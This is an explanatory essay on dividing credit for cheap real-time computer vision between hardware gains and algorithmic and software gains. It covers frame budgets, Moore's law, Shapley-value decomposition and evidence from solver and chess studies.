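# Cheap real-time computer vision: how much is owed to hardware and how much to software

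## What does it take for computer vision to be both real-time and cheap?

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as what objects a photograph shows, where a face is, or how the car ahead is moving. Early programs took minutes to process a single picture. Phones and inexpensive circuit boards now process live video, often doing harder tasks than those programs attempted. This became possible because processors came to do far more arithmetic for the same money, and because researchers found methods and wrote code that need less arithmetic. To predict when the next vision task will become cheap, we need some idea of how much each change contributed.

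### Keeping up with a camera

A video camera produces still pictures, or frames, often 15 to 30 of them a second. Vision is real-time when the computer finishes processing each frame before it needs the next. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) defines a detector, a system that spots objects in images, as real-time if it processes a frame in less time than the gap between frames. That gap sets the frame budget, the time available for one frame, which can also be expressed as the number of operations a processor can do in that time. The budget is about 33 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) at 30 frames a second and about 67 at 15.

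A vision program may have to share the time available for each frame with other tasks. *Dot-Flik* (2026) describes a small camera unit for monitoring insects that runs at 30 frames a second, or about 33 milliseconds a frame. Fetching each picture from the camera took 12.6 milliseconds, excluding the deliberate waiting that holds the unit to its frame rate. Detecting motion took 6.2 milliseconds and streaming the output took 1.5, which left about 12.8 spare. A heavier vision program that replaced motion detection on that unit would therefore have about 19 milliseconds to process each frame.

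A system can keep pace with video and still react late. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a small Nvidia computer board counts fruit in video and puts out a result every 33 milliseconds, yet each frame takes between 121 and 156 milliseconds to get from the video decoder to the tracking stage. The board keeps pace because its stages work on different frames at the same time. The delay hardly matters for counting fruit, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about two metres in 150 milliseconds. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) criticises the usual plots of speed against accuracy on the ground that the scene has changed by the time the algorithm finishes. Extra graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) let a system handle more frames but do not shorten the wait for any one of them, as *Chanakya* (2021) notes. The costs worked out below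 are for keeping pace, and an application that also needs a short delay will cost more.

### Measuring the work and the speed

Older writing on computer vision gives processor speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Some instructions take longer than others, and real programs rarely run at the advertised rate, so MIPS figures allow only rough comparisons between machines.

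Current work counts floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. FLOPs, with a small s, are the operations a task needs, while FLOPS, with a capital S, are the operations a chip performs each second. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) note in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* that chip makers count that pair as two operations, while vision researchers usually count it as one. A careless comparison of a network with a chip can therefore be wrong by a factor of two. The figures here use the chip makers' count.

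Training sets a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, from many example images. Inference runs the trained network on a new image. Training happens once, usually on large machines, before anybody installs a camera, but inference happens for every frame, so it has to fit the frame budget. Inference also tends to account for most of the computing cost of a widely used system. Desislavov and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 90%.

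The time inference takes depends on the algorithm, the implementation and the chip. An algorithm is a method of computing an answer, and a better one can need far fewer operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the textbook example of sorting. Many simple sorting methods take a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, *n*, while quicksort takes about *n* log *n* steps on average, which is very roughly 50,000 times fewer for a million items.

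The implementation, the code that carries out the algorithm on a given chip, can matter as much as the algorithm, even when the arithmetic stays the same. Chen (2025), in *Software Performance Engineering*, an MIT lecture course, uses the example of multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each. The ordinary method needs about 137 billion operations. The test machine has 18 processor cores and a peak speed of 836 billion operations a second, which it would reach only if its circuits were never idle. Each row of the table keeps the improvements of the rows above it.

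| Version of the code | Running time (seconds) | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 0.001% |
| Same loops in C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 0.09% |
| Compiler told to optimise | 54.6 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 5.4% |
| Work split into blocks that fit fast memory | 1.30 | 12.6% |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 41.7% |

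The last version is about 53,000 times faster than the first on the same machine. Much of the gain comes from using memory more efficiently. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast cache and has to wait whenever it needs one from main memory. Reordering the loops cuts those waits without changing the result, and this alone made the C program 6.5 times faster. Chen warns that matrix multiplication is exceptional and that most programs have less to gain. Neural networks, however, spend most of their time on similar arithmetic.

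### From operations to the price of a camera

A chip keeps up with a camera if

operations per frame × frames per second ≤ peak speed × share of peak speed used.

A vision system runs in real time when the chip's actual speed is at least as high as the number of operations required each second. That number is the operations per frame, which depend on the algorithm, times the frame rate. The chip's actual speed is its peak speed times the share of that peak the software uses, which depends on how well the implementation suits the chip. The hardware cost per camera is the price of the cheapest device that meets this condition.

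AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the usual version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Desislavov and colleagues count 1.42 billion operations per image, so running it at 30 frames a second takes 42.6 billion operations a second. If the code reaches a quarter of the chip's peak speed, the device needs a peak of about 170 billion FLOPS. That fraction is reasonable for well-engineered code but generous for other code, since Chen's program reached it only in its seventh version. Desislavov and colleagues found a similar shortfall on Nvidia's GPUs. The GPUs' "tensor cores", circuits built for neural-network arithmetic, have very high theoretical speeds, but real networks gain much less because some of their operations can't run on them.

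At 15 frames a second, the requirement halves to about 85 billion operations a second. If the program has only 19 of the 33 milliseconds for each frame, as on the insect camera, it rises to about 300 billion. To raise AlexNet's contest score, its designers ran the network on ten crops of each picture and averaged the answers. Doing the same on live video would take ten times as many operations, and a chip with a peak of 1.7 trillion a second.

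If a dollar bought one billion FLOPS of peak speed (an invented price), the AlexNet camera would need a $170 chip. An algorithm that did the same job with a tenth of the operations would reduce that to $17, and so would chips that were ten times faster for the same price. Code that used half of the chip's peak speed instead of a quarter would reduce the $170 to $85. These gains multiply, so a tenfold better algorithm on a tenfold better chip would need only $1.70 of computing. Real devices don't come in such small portions, and the board, memory and camera cost money whatever the chip does.

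### Moore's law and the two explanations

People who credit hardware usually mean Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, originally described the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Chips with very few components were expensive per component, and chips with too many failed too often in manufacture. The cheapest number was then about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In that year he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction. The slower rate has held up well. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years, in the data behind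 Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*.

In everyday use, however, "Moore's law" often means that computing speed per dollar, or price-performance, keeps growing. The programming blog Coding Horror prefers this looser definition in *Moore's Law in Practical Terms*. Price-performance is what matters for the price of a camera, but it doesn't always grow in step with transistor count. After about 2004, for instance, clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. Chip makers used the extra transistors to add cores, and a program written for one core gained little from the other seventeen in Chen's machine.

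One explanation for cheap real-time vision is that better hardware made arithmetic so cheap that methods once confined to laboratories could run on a phone. There is a lot of evidence for this. Transistor counts grew by a factor of about 25 million over fifty years, and for much of that time an old program ran faster on each new machine without any work by vision researchers. Hernandez and Brown, who study progress in algorithms, accept that Moore's law explains much of the path from mainframes to smartphones. Some vision networks also need so much computation that they are usable only because of chips built to run them. The most accurate image classifier that Desislavov and colleagues list, ViT-G/14 from 2021, needs by their estimate 5,270 billion operations per image, about 3,700 times as many as AlexNet. If the hardware explanation is right, an old vision program on a present-day phone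 should be able to do most of what phones now do.

According to the software explanation, computer vision became real-time and cheap mostly because each frame takes less computation, and also because code wastes less of the chip. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, when Moore's law would have given a factor of 11. Their figure is for training, so it does not carry over directly to the computation per frame, but it shows that methods improved faster than chips on a vision task in those years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) likewise attributes part of the ImageNet gains to algorithms, alongside computing power and data. Supporters can add that much of the newer hardware is of little use until someone rewrites the code for it, as Chen's table shows. If they are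 right, a new program should run surprisingly well on an old machine.

Hardware and software gains multiply, so both explanations can be partly true, and the argument is over their shares. Estimating those shares requires holding accuracy fixed. Desislavov and colleagues list a 2019 network, EfficientNet-B1, that needs 1.40 billion operations per image, practically the same as AlexNet, but its first guess is right for 79.1% of the test images, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet. Comparing operations alone would therefore show almost no progress in algorithms over seven years. There is also no simple way to convert accuracy into speed afterwards. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater feat than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. They therefore define progress in algorithms as a fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level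 of performance, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the same definition of algorithmic efficiency.

Speeds on today's cheap devices also need to be read alongside accuracy. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) collects speeds for object detection, the task of finding and naming each object in a picture. The fastest set-ups on microcontrollers, the very cheap chips inside household appliances, take between 100 and 660 milliseconds per image, while one detector on a mid-range device takes 139. But the fastest microcontroller set-up typically shrinks the picture to 128 by 128 pixels, and microcontrollers in this fast mode score only 7 to 17% on mean average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, on which 100% is perfect. The mid-range device works on pictures 448 pixels across and scores 33%.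 The two sets of figures come from different compilations, so the comparison is rough, but the accuracy gap is too large to be explained by differences in measurement alone.

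## How can credit be divided between hardware and software?

Comparing a 1990s vision program on a machine of its time with a current program on a phone shows the combined effect of better chips and better software. Dividing that effect between them requires at least two more measurements, and often a rule for handling gains that neither change would have produced alone.

### The old-and-new comparison

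The most direct method is to run both an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine. Suppose the task is to find the faces in one picture, with these invented running times:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| New program | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |

The new machine and the new program each make the task ten times faster, with or without the other, so together they make it 100 times faster. Dividing the credit by seconds saved doesn't work well, because if the task originally took 1,000 seconds, whichever change comes first saves 900 seconds and the other saves only 90.

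Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a gain is the number of tenfold steps in it: 1 for a tenfold gain, 2 for a hundredfold gain. The shares are then

hardware's share = log(hardware gain) ÷ log(total gain)

and the same for software. In the example each change supplies one of the two tenfold steps, so each gets half the credit. If the new machine were 100 times faster and the new program 10 times faster, hardware would supply two steps of three and get 67%.

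Filling in all four cells with real programs is difficult. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did it in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using one computer from 1999 and another from 2019. They tested SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. One old program's source code seems to be lost, and another program would not run on any recent system. Old programs rebuilt for modern 64-bit machines often solved fewer problems or crashed. Old versions of Linux were hard to obtain and lack drivers for modern chips, so the team used recent operating systems and compilers on both machines. The comparison therefore does not measure any gain from better compilers, because all four cells include it.

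The credit given to hardware also depends on the program tested. Of 200 test problems, the old program Grasp solved 73 on the 1999 machine and 76 on the 2019 one, while siege, another old program, went from 37 to 93. Someone who tested only Grasp would conclude that twenty years of hardware progress had barely helped with this task.

### When the gains do not multiply

Many vision results are accuracies, which can't grow tenfold. Suppose a researcher trains an old and a new image-recognition method, each with an old and a new amount of computing power, and gets these invented accuracies:

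| | Old amount of compute | New amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 50% | 60% |
| New algorithm | 55% | 80% |

The total gain is 30 points, from 50 to 80. If the algorithm changes first, it adds 5 points and compute then adds 25. If compute changes first, it adds 10 points and the algorithm then adds 20. The algorithm's contribution is therefore 5 or 20 points, depending only on which change comes first.

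The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages over every possible order:

- algorithm: (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points, or 42% of the gain
- compute: (25 + 10) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points, or 58% of the gain

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this rule combines. The contributions add up to the total. The order of the causes makes no difference. A cause that never changes the result gets no credit. The contributions scale with the outcome, and when two outcomes are added, each cause's contributions to them are added too.

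These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but they don't settle what caused what. The new algorithm alone adds 5 points and the new compute alone adds 10. The other 15 of the 30 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits this interaction evenly, giving 7.5 points to each side. Audoly and colleagues get the same even split in an algebraic example where two inputs are multiplied together. The four accuracies don't show that an even split is right, so any single share is partly a convention.

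The choice of convention can change the conclusion. Without the new algorithm, accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, so 67% of the 30-point gain depended on the algorithm. Without the new compute, it would fall to 55%, so 83% of the gain depended on compute. These shares add up to 150% because each includes all of the extra gain from combining the two. Measured by what each change achieves alone, the algorithm's share is 17% and compute's is 33%, which add up to only 50%. A claim that algorithms "account for" some share of progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calculation produced it.

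Improving hardware and software together can help more than the two separate gains combined. In the comparison by Fichte and colleagues, running newer programs on the old machine raised the average share of problems solved by about 20 percentage points, and running the old programs on a newer machine raised it by about 14. Making both changes raised it by 69 points.

The split also depends on the unit of measurement, even when the gains multiply exactly. In an invented example, a task that took 1,000 seconds is run on a machine that is 100 times faster, with a program that is 10 times faster. Hardware gets 67% of the credit on a logarithmic scale, but only about 55% when Shapley averaging is applied to the seconds saved. Logarithms are the better choice for speeds and prices, where people care about ratios. Accuracy has no equally natural scale.

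### Measuring the cost of an old result

Researchers often can't compare old and new systems directly, because they lack the old machine or can't afford to train the old method at a modern scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of thinking about progress in algorithms, as less computation for the same performance or as better performance from the same computation. For a camera, the first means finding the smallest chip that reaches a given accuracy, and the second means finding the highest accuracy possible in the computing time allowed per frame.

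The fixed-threshold method takes the first approach. The researcher picks a level of performance that an old system reached, finds newer methods that also reach it, and counts the operations each one needs. The software gain is the old count divided by the lowest new one. The researcher estimates the hardware gain separately, from chip trends such as Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown used this method and found a 44-fold software gain at AlexNet's accuracy. Compared with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, that would give software about 61% of the credit on a logarithmic scale.

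The method assumes that the number of operations is a fair measure of cost, although a chip may run some kinds of operation far more slowly than others. It also assumes that the old system reached its result reasonably efficiently. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. Hernandez and Brown note that the factor would have been 30 instead of 44 if AlexNet's designers had stopped there.

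The same calculation can be done for inference, using the prices of finished AI services. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score with language models fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year through hardware and about 3 a year through algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware gets roughly a fifth of the credit. The figures depended strongly on the score chosen.

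That dependence is a general problem. Suppose an old and a new method both make errors on 40% of pictures when they use one unit of computation. The old method halves its errors each time the computation grows 100-fold, and the new one halves them each time it grows tenfold. Suppose also that chips became ten times faster between the two. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Errors allowed | Units needed, old method | Units needed, new method | Software gain | Software's share of the credit |
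|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75% |

The two methods and the chips are the same in every row, yet software's share ranges from zero to three quarters depending on the accuracy target. Hardware gets more of the credit when the target is low, because the old method can reach it with a modest amount of extra computation. At a high target the old method needs enormous amounts, and if its accuracy levels off below the target, no amount is enough. The software gain is then infinite and hardware's share is zero.

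Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect directly on language models by comparing the LSTM, a neural network design that was standard before 2017, with the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy threshold and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

For vision the evidence is more mixed. A model that *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fits to published ImageNet results implies that the training computation needed to reach a given accuracy halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 20 days for 88%, which was close to the best result of the time. The paper warns that the model may fail outside the range of its data, so the 20-day figure may be unreliable. Hernandez and Brown, who ran the networks themselves, found that efficiency doubled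 every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The accuracy threshold probably matters most near the limit of what the older methods can do.

### Fitting a formula to published results

In the fitted-model method, a researcher records the accuracy, amount of computation, amount of training data and year of many published systems, then finds the formula that best predicts accuracy from the other three. If, in an invented example, systems that use ten times more computation gain as much accuracy as systems that are two years newer but use the same computation, then two years of better methods are worth a tenfold increase in computation, or about 3.2-fold a year.

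The formula can also estimate the cells that nobody has tested, such as the accuracy of 2012 methods with 2021 computation. These estimates make Shapley averaging possible for three causes (algorithms, compute and data), which requires eight cells and averages over the six orders in which the causes can change. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses the method this way for ImageNet.

This kind of formula uses the year as a proxy for the quality of the algorithms. Any improvement over time that isn't measured as more computation or data, including better code libraries for GPUs, counts as algorithmic progress. The model assumes a constant rate of improvement, because there were too few results to estimate a rate for each year. It also assumes that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the system. The LSTM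 and transformer measurements contradict this last assumption for at least one important change of method.

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that laboratories choose how much computing power and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the formula attributes part of the methods' gains to data, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. If better methods lead laboratories to use less data, progress looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. Whitfill notes that these sizes depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the error can run in either direction. Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much computation each method gets. That is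 a good reason to trust a small experiment comparing old and new methods over a large fitted model when the two disagree.

### Choices that move the answer

The choice of start and end dates can affect the split as much as the method does, because software tends to improve in jumps. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, while software doesn't improve for eight years and then becomes 32 times faster in the ninth. Over the first eight years, hardware gets all the credit. Over the full ten years, both gains are 32-fold and each gets half. A study covering only the last two years would give hardware 17%. Real progress can be nearly this uneven. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the logarithmic gain in language-model training efficiency at the scale of 2023. Shares can also change gradually. *benchmarking an old chess engine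 on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no fixed percentage can describe hardware's part in chess progress, because each further increase in computing power adds less playing strength.

The choice of baseline method has a similar influence. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger training runs that all use the same improved transformer, which is always twice as efficient as the plain version. The gain over the plain transformer stays at a factor of two, which implies no algorithmic progress. But if the baseline is the LSTM, which falls further behind as the runs grow, efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm never changes.

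Part of the credit depends on whether researchers adapt the old program to the new machine before comparing it with a new one. An old program written for one core leaves the other 17 in Chen's machine idle, so comparing it with a new program that uses them all credits the cores' contribution, about 18-fold in the matrix example, to software. If the old program is first rewritten to use all the cores, the same gain is credited to hardware. Neither choice is wrong, but researchers have to state which one they made.

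New programs can also perform poorly on old machines. In tests by Fichte and colleagues, MapleSat19, a logic program that won a 2019 contest, solved only 77 problems on the 1999 computer, while a slightly older rival solved 106. They suspect this was partly because MapleSat19 was tuned for modern hardware. The researcher Paul Christiano raised the same issue in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would answer the question.

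Some methods help only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes tests in which one group of improvements to language models had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse, while another group helped at every size. Phones and inexpensive boards run small vision networks, so an improvement measured on the largest systems may help them much less, or not at all, when each frame must be processed within 33 milliseconds.

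People can use more computation because chips got cheaper or because they spent more money, and only the first is progress in hardware. Hernandez and Brown start from an estimate that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times more computation in 2018 than in 2012. Chips improving twofold every two years explain a factor of 8 over that time. The remaining factor of about 37,500 came from larger budgets and from running many chips at once, so on a logarithmic scale better chips supplied only about a sixth of the growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better hardware, larger spending on hardware and better algorithms as three separate factors that multiply, and puts the growth in spending at roughly 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. A finding that compute supplied half of the progress on ImageNet would therefore not show that cheaper chips supplied half. The distinction matters even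 more for cheap cameras, because spending ten times more on each chip would make them expensive.

Measuring progress in dollars instead of operations doesn't separate the contributions of hardware and software either, though cost is what buyers care about. In DAWNBench, a public contest, the cost of training a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown attribute the drop to better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and code that used each chip more fully.

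Finally, none of these calculations works well for a task that no earlier system could do. No program before AlexNet had matched its accuracy, so Hernandez and Brown had no older system whose operations they could count, and their factor of 44 covers only progress after AlexNet. They argue that the methods behind a first success may save 100 times as much computation or more, which would make 44 a serious underestimate of progress in algorithms. Extending an old method's curve gives a guess at the computation it would have needed, but the guess may be astronomically large and not very informative. Fichte and colleagues avoided the difficulty by giving every program 900 seconds and counting the problems it solved. This always produces a number, but it doesn't distinguish a program that needed 901 seconds from one that would have needed a century.

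### Cheaper, possible and widespread

Several disagreements about hardware and software arise because people are answering different questions. Hardware's share of the credit for making a task possible can differ from its share for making it cheaper or more widespread.

Logarithmic shares suit the question of what made a task cheaper, because the task already worked at some price and that price fell by a factor that can be split between hardware and software. The difficulties above still apply, but the question has a meaningful numerical answer.

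Dividing credit into shares works badly when the question is what made a task possible. If a product is useless below 75% accuracy, then with the earlier invented accuracies of 50%, 55%, 60% and 80%, only the new algorithm and the new compute together are good enough. Both were necessary, and it makes no sense to say that one of them made the product 42% possible. If 58% were enough, the new compute alone would have sufficed, and if 52% were enough, either change alone would have. The answer depends on the accuracy that the job requires, so measuring only falling costs will not show what made the task possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes this point with a test on which a score of 50% gets cheaper every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%.

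How widely cheap computer vision spreads depends on the price of the whole product and what people will pay for it. Suppose the computing in a camera costs $170 and buyers will accept no more than $20 for that part (invented numbers). Chips then become five times cheaper, which cuts the cost to $34, but the camera still doesn't sell. A better algorithm halves the cost to $17, and the camera sells in millions. Hardware accounts for 70% of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, but the algorithm set off the sales because it came last. If the two improvements had come in the opposite order, the chips would have set off the sales.

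Adoption can also lag far behind improvements in both hardware and software. Hernandez and Brown cite research showing that it took about 30 years from the start of the information technology era for more than half of US homes to have a personal computer. The date when cheap vision devices became common is therefore poor evidence of when the technology became cheap enough, and even poorer evidence of which improvement made it so.

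## What have such studies found elsewhere in computing?

Most studies that divide credit between hardware and software look at problems with exact answers, such as planning and logic puzzles, or at games, where ratings record progress. Few of the researchers had a complete comparison of old and new hardware and software, and several relied on measurements by people who sell or write the programs.

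### Optimisation solvers

An airline assigning crews to flights, or a factory planning production, can write its costs and limits as equations and use a program called an optimisation solver to find the cheapest plan. In a linear program, quantities can be fractional, such as 3.7 tonnes of steel. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, because an airline can't send half a crew, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies have sold successive versions of the same solvers since about 1990. Running an old and a new version on the same computer shows how much faster the software has become.

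Robert Bixby, who headed the solver company Gurobi, built a test set of 1,892 real-world mixed-integer problems from universities and industry. Hernandez and Brown plotted solvers' results on it by release date and found that solver speed on fixed hardware had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That is roughly a 680,000-fold gain, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar hardware-independent gain of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart from Bixby that runs to 2019.

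Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains, and that they know of no related field with faster measured progress. But Bixby stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, so a problem that would have taken an old solver a month counts as eight hours. This makes the old solvers look better than they were.

The figure of 680,000 must come from multiplying the gains between successive versions, so it doesn't mean that any single problem was solved 680,000 times faster. Even if the oldest version had used the full 30,000 seconds allowed on every problem, the newest would have had to average 0.04 seconds to be that much faster.

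A direct comparison gives a much smaller gain. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a test by Andrea Lodi of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, another commercial solver. The average speed-up (a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios) was 68-fold over 1,734 problems, whereas a doubling every 13 months would have given about 28,000-fold. Lodi's figure is too low because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and the calculation had to use that time limit for the rest. Moore's law would have given 256-fold over those 16 years, which is more than Lodi's figure but far less than the 13-month doubling implies.

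Koch and colleagues ran two sets of commercial solvers, from about 2001 and about 2020, on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem they used the fastest time from each set, because the best solver varies by problem. On problems that both sets could finish within a day, the newer solvers were on average about 9 times faster at linear programs and about 50 times faster at mixed-integer programs.

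The team measured the hardware gain in two small separate tests. Current solvers don't run on the 32-bit computers of 2001, so the team ran a solver from 2000 on both an old Pentium III computer and the modern one. The modern computer was about 20 times faster on average, with results from 16-fold to 47-fold on 33 linear programs. Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives a total of 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer ones. This assumes that the new solvers would have gained as much from the modern machine as the old one did. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* describes the study as also running new solvers on old hardware, but the study did not do so.

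The 20-fold hardware gain is small for two decades in which Moore's law would have given about 1,000-fold. A program from 2001 benefits automatically from faster clocks and memory, but it can't use extra cores without a substantial redesign, and programmers must at least recompile it before it can use new kinds of instruction. The solvers from 2020 could use up to eight cores, so part of the gain credited to software depended on hardware that the old programs left idle. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 57% of mixed-integer progress if the hardware gain is the 20-fold that the team measured, but would account for only 36% if it were the gain given by Moore's law.

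The 50-fold average also leaves out the problems on which software made the most difference. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a 2017 benchmark collection, even with a full day on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average to solve them. Koch and colleagues declined to include these failures in a single speed-up figure, because the result would depend on how much time was assigned to each failure. Counting each failure as one hour gives a 37-fold gain over the whole collection. Counting it as 24 hours gives 335-fold, and counting it as 100 times that, as a penalty, gives 8,125-fold.

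Faster hardware would have helped little with those failures. Running the old solvers for a day instead of two hours, which is equivalent to using a computer 12 times faster, solved only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, better algorithms nearly always account for the first solution of a hard problem. Algorithms and hardware then typically both shorten the solving time until the problem counts as easy, after which any further gain comes mostly from hardware.

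The team lists biases in both directions. Companies have tuned their solvers on the published test collections, which makes new versions look better than they are. But people tend to write down only problems that current solvers can handle, so the collections under-represent problems that nobody can yet solve.

A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), is broadly consistent with these results. It estimates the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at between 1,000-fold and a million-fold for mixed-integer problems, which places the total that Koch and colleagues found at the low end. It also reports that solvers now use GPUs effectively for linear programs. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used them, according to Koch and colleagues, because GPUs are best at dense tables of numbers and the tables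 in these problems consist mostly of zeros. GPUs had been widely available for a decade by then, but they did not help with these problems until researchers found methods that suited them.

### Logic solvers

Fichte and colleagues set up their four-cell test of SAT solvers as a contest between new programs on the old computer and old programs on the new one, with three programs on each side. The table shows how many of the 200 problems at least one program in each group solved:

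| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs (1996–2003) | 87 | 124 |
| New programs (2016–2019) | 124 | 198 |

The contest ended in a tie at 124, and Shapley averaging gives hardware and software half the credit each. The same method gives software 55% when applied to the average program's results.

The team also ran programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote several generations of SAT method in a uniform style and without tricks for particular chips. His programs therefore come closer to a test of the algorithms alone. The method that was standard in the early 1990s solved 6 problems on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 one, so it gained nothing from twenty years of hardware progress. Its successor went from 31 to 98. The results changed when a preprocessor, a program that simplifies each problem, ran first. The old method then solved 4 problems on the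 1999 machine and 45 on the 2019 one, while the newer method solved 31 on the 1999 machine. With the preprocessor, moving the old method to the newer machine therefore added more solved problems than switching to the newer method on the 1999 machine.

The choice of test problems probably helped the old programs and the old machine. The problems had to fit into the old computer's memory, so Fichte and colleagues left out the enormous ones from recent contests and limited every run to 512 megabytes. They also tested only programs that use a single core. They warn that their findings may not hold for other sets of problems.

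Some researchers have since argued that SAT solving has seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. To test that claim, Biere, who has written several leading solvers, reran contest winners from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware and concluded that solvers are still getting faster.

### Chess

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports that Adamczewski (2022) compared chess programs at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software to their historical progress. An older, cruder estimate in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) is similar. It draws on the programmer Bob Hyatt's tests of the chess program Crafty, which suggest that hardware contributed about 800 Elo rating points and software about 360. A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating should win about 76% of the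 available points.

Christiano worried that part of the software gain might come from adapting programs to bigger machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to test this. In the first, the old program plays on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds the least computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to win. In Christiano's example, the new program would need only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old program would need 10,000 times that of the new hardware. Software would then be worth a factor of 100 by the first match and 10,000 by the second. The first match measures improvement at the job the old program was written for. The gap between the two factors reflects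 how much better the new program uses a large machine.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, versions of a leading free chess program released eight years apart. Computing power explained 30 to 50% of the rating gain, which leaves at least half to software. The size of the gain is uncertain. The newer version is 631 points stronger when Stockfish's developers play the two against each other, but only 379 points stronger in a rating list that includes many different programs. A 379-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 90%, and a 631-point lead to about 97%.

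The Stockfish result doesn't necessarily contradict Adamczewski's. Strong programs gain less from extra computing power, so hardware should account for more of the improvement in a history that includes weak early programs than in a comparison of two strong recent ones.

### Surveys of many fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered evidence on SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software would account for a third to a half of the total improvement.

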